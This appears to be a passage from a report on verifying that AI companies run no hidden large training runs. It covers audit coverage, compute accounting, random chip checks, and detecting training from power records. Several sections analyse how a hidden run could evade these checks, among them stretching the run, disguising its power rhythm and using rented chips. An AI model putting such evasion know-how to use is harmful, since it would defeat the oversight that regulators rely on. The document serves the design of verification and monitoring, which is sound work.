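The gaps in an audit must add up to less computing than a hidden run would need. If the auditor can't explain 0.4% of Google's chip-hours and has also missed 0.4% of its chips, neither gap alone is large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the two together are. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer for this, such as halving the size of run that each part of the check must rule out.

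If the company spreads a run of 10^26 FLOP over a year, or the auditor has only annual totals, the run's share falls to a quarter of what it would be over ninety days. The audit coverage needed to rule out the run at Google then rises from 99.3% to 99.84%.

The auditor should also assume that the hidden run was efficient. An auditor who assumes 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic might stop once fewer than 32,500 chips are unexplained, but a company that reached 50% in 8-bit arithmetic would need only 13,000 for the same run.

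| Assumptions, for Google | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 40%, 16-bit | 99.93% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| One year, 40%, 16-bit | 99.98% | 99.84% | 98.4% |
| 90 days, 50%, 8-bit | 99.97% | 99.74% | 97.4% |
| One year, 50%, 8-bit | 99.994% | 99.94% | 99.4% |

Under the strictest assumptions, ruling out a 10^26 FLOP run requires about as much audit coverage as ruling out a 10^25 FLOP run does under the standard assumptions.

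### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues call this kind of audit compute accounting. The auditor measures how much AI computing a company did and checks that its declared uses account for a high fraction of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre operator could show this by keeping a register of the jobs on its chips, which the auditor tests in several ways.

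An auditor can test a declared job by rerunning part of it. The company supplies the code and data for a randomly chosen stretch, and the auditor checks that the second run gives approximately the same result. Both sides have to trust the machines that do this, since they handle some of the company's most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart consider that hard to achieve. Storage is a smaller obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the records of a large model's inference would add about 0.01% or less to its cost.

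Auditors could also classify jobs without reading any code, using measurements such as power draw and the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced state could defeat many of these methods. They are more hopeful about an approach in which inspectors read the code once, record the measurements a permitted job produces, and afterwards check only that the measurements still match.

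The auditor can leave some chips out of the audit. Chips in a large pre-training run constantly exchange updates, whereas chips running a chatbot send users only a little text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. A pod could answer users' questions but couldn't usefully join a large pre-training run, and inspectors could confirm the arrangement with visits and cameras. If Google put 80% of its chips in such pods, a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3% of the rest, so the auditor would have to explain 96.7% of the remaining chip-hours instead of 99.3% of all chip-hours.

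The slow links might rule out serving images or video. The pods could still generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, which California's law counts towards the size of a run. So this method is better at excluding pre-training than at excluding everything the law measures.

### How many chip-hours a declared job explains

Even if the auditor confirms that a declared job took place, it may not have needed all the chip-hours the company attributes to it. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating what it should have needed:

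chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

One recommendation is that auditors assume a high utilisation, because too low a figure can hide a run. Suppose the auditor assumes 40% but the company's declared jobs reach 50%. Jobs that took 80% of the fleet's time would then appear to have taken all of it. At Google, the other 20% could hold about three ninety-day runs of 10^27 FLOP.

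But if the assumption is too high, an honest company looks guilty. A company that reaches 38% utilisation when the auditor assumes 40% can explain only 95% of its chip-hours, and the missing 5% is more than seven times what a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at Google. To rule out one such run this way, the auditor would have to know the fleet's average utilisation to within about a quarter of a percentage point. That would be hard, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job and the hardware, according to Baker and colleagues.

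One suggestion is that auditors could help companies reach the assumed level of utilisation. An auditor could also compare each chip's power use and data traffic with the pattern its declared job should produce, and count the chip-hours that match. This avoids estimating utilisation, but it needs reliable reference patterns for every kind of job.

Customers' jobs are easier to count because the cloud company already bills for them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total FLOP, check the sum against billed chip-hours, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. The check would expose a job that was billed but not reported.

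US law may limit what a regulator can find out about customers' computing. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the government can probably require cloud companies to report objective measures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. In Lu's view, forcing the companies to reveal encrypted customer data could be an unconstitutional search, and making them build tools to decrypt it is probably compelled speech. On this argument, a regulator could demand a customer's chip-hours but would probably need the customer's consent to re-run its jobs.

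### Checking chips at random

An auditor can also look for the run directly, by checking what randomly chosen chips are doing at randomly chosen times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one way to do this. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory, and the developer would later have to show inspectors which training run had produced them.

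Divide the audit period into chip-intervals, each of them one chip for, say, one minute. If a fraction f of the intervals belongs to the hidden run, and a check always recognises training, the probability that n random checks find the run is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to ninety-day runs on the chips Google owned. The last column gives the number of false alarms in the 95% sample if checks wrongly flag other work as training 1% of the time.

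| Run | Share | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.5% | 45 | 69 | 0.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.65% | 460 | 710 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.065% | 4,600 | 7,100 | 46 |

Random checks can detect a run that uses 0.65% of a fleet of five million chips, even though a run that small could be lost in an auditor's totals. Each check looks at one chip, so the size of the fleet matters only through the run's share of it, f. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 3 ÷ f checks. For a run on 32,500 chips, that is one check for every 11,000 chips in the fleet. If the fleet doubles and the run stays the same size, the auditor needs twice as many checks in total but no more per chip.

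Stretching out the run wouldn't evade the sampled checks either, as long as they continue. Five checks a day would have about a 95% chance of finding a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP at Google. Spread over a year, the same run would take up a quarter as large a share of the chips but face four times as many checks, so the chance of finding it would be almost the same, though the auditor may find it later.

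### What weakens the sample

The formula assumes that every check detects training. If only half do, the auditor needs twice as many checks. If the test can't detect that type of run, extra checks don't help.

False alarms are a bigger problem for small runs. A sample sized for 95% confidence contains about three intervals from the run, whatever the run's size. At 10^26 FLOP, the sample also contains about five false alarms, and an auditor can investigate all eight cases, but at 10^25 FLOP it contains 46 false alarms.

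Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or job more closely. An auditor who couldn't follow up and had to judge by the number of alarms alone would need much larger samples. With a test that recognises 96% of training, and a 5% risk of wrongly accusing the company, the auditor would need roughly 90 checks for the largest run, 3,600 for the middle one and 290,000 for the smallest.

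An audit that samples jobs also has to draw them in proportion to their chip-hours, because a training run might be a single entry in a register of millions. If every job were equally likely to be drawn, the auditor would probably miss the run, however many chips it used. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that if each item has a 10% chance of inspection, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of including a single bad item. Neither the company nor anyone working for it should be able to predict or influence which jobs are drawn.

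An auditor who samples chips from a list cannot find a run on chips missing from that list. Outside estimates are far too rough to provide the list. Epoch AI's 90% range for the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 spans 1.6 million H100e, almost fifty times what a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies. The auditor needs an inventory of individual chips, checked against the sellers' records and through site visits.

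*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government projects have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about large clusters but warns that they could miss small secret ones. An audit of a hyperscaler is more likely to miss rented chips than secret clusters, because the company rents many of the chips it uses and these appear in another company's inventory.

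### Detecting training from a power meter

A power meter suits an auditor because it can sit outside the company's hardware and doesn't require access to code. In most large training runs, all the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The detector cuts the power record into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually.

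Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated five-minute records. When the operator did not try to hide the run, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

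They also simulated operators who tried to hide their runs, and most methods made little difference. Against the most effective method, a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small-scale experiment, that method also raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%. If the penalty is similar for large models, hiding from the meter would nearly double the run's share of the fleet and make it easier for random checks to find.

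These results come from a model of a data centre, because the researchers had no measurements from a real one. They based the training half of the model on published data, but they built the inference half themselves and haven't compared it with real power records. In the standard simulation, the training run took 90% of the AI power behind the meter, and the detector still worked when they reduced this share to a fifth. A ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP at Amazon's New Carlisle site would take under 5% of the chips, well below any share they tested, so an auditor would probably want a meter on each building or row of servers.

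The detector also responds to any strong, regular rhythm, and some inference batches have one. It couldn't easily pick out a secret run at a site where the company openly trains other models. The method therefore suits sites that the company says it uses only for inference.

Sensors closer to the chips may do better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours and trained a model only on the pattern of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. The test used real hardware, but on a very small scale. The method depends on a clean recording of the permitted work, because an incomplete one can undermine the check and a corrupt one can make the monitor miss training without warning. Covering a whole fleet could also take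 millions of sensors.

### How much computing a power record leaves unexplained

Every operation uses energy, so a company's electricity use limits how much computing it could have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how tight that limit is. The energy per operation varies a lot with the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operations they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. The same amount of electricity could therefore power very different amounts of computing.

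The hidden work has to fit in the time that the declared work leaves free, and its energy has to fit within the auditor's uncertainty about how much the declared work should have used. The table gives the most hidden work that the power record can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared format. Each row adds to the knowledge or assumptions in the rows above it.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded |
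|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles measured parts of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power varied less | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. It is a worst case that real hardware may not reach. But in tests, pairs of runs used the same total energy even though one run did extra work equal to up to 41% of the machine's capacity. The true limit for an auditor who knows only the energy and the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower rows also require the auditor to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for determining it is ready to use.

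Even the best figure is far too imprecise to rule out a hidden run at a hyperscaler. If 5.9% applied to every chip Google owned at the end of 2025, about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP over ninety days could go unaccounted for in the power record, more than twice the largest run considered here. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single GPUs and don't claim that the figure applies to whole facilities. It does suggest that power is more useful for recognising training than for measuring total computation.

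### Whether the precision is within reach

Auditing known fleets may be practical, largely because of what companies already record. Cloud companies count chip-hours to bill customers, large clusters are hard to hide, and a few hundred good random checks would find a run of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible, even soon, if governments want it enough. They argue that access can often replace technology, since an inspector who can walk in and read the code has less need for special chips or sensors. They also say that most of the methods they describe need years of research first.

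The opposing case is that developers will need fewer and fewer operations to train a dangerous model, while fleets keep growing. Baker and colleagues, who are broadly optimistic about verification, accept much of this. They think it is probably impossible to prevent runs of a given size indefinitely, and that sensors outside the chips are best suited to the early stages of an agreement, when a small undeclared fraction matters less. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while society prepares defences against capabilities that will later take little compute to develop.

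The smaller the run, the more complete an audit must be to rule it out. At the end of 2025, an auditor with access to a company's records could probably have ruled out a run of 10^27 FLOP with fairly crude methods. Ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP would have required good random sampling and a nearly complete inventory. No method described here has been shown to be precise enough to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP across a whole fleet.

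If the earlier projections hold, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 0.4% of Google's chips by the end of 2028, and 750 checks would find it. Training a model as capable as one that took 10^27 FLOP in 2025 might by then take only 0.015% to 0.002% of the chips, so finding that run would take 20,000 to 150,000 checks.

Automation could make 150,000 checks feasible, since that is only about one for every 500 chips in a fleet of 78 million. But with a 1% false-alarm rate, those checks would produce 1,500 false alarms and about three real detections. The auditor would need a test that is wrong perhaps once in ten thousand checks, and an inventory that omits fewer than 1,500 of the 78 million chips.
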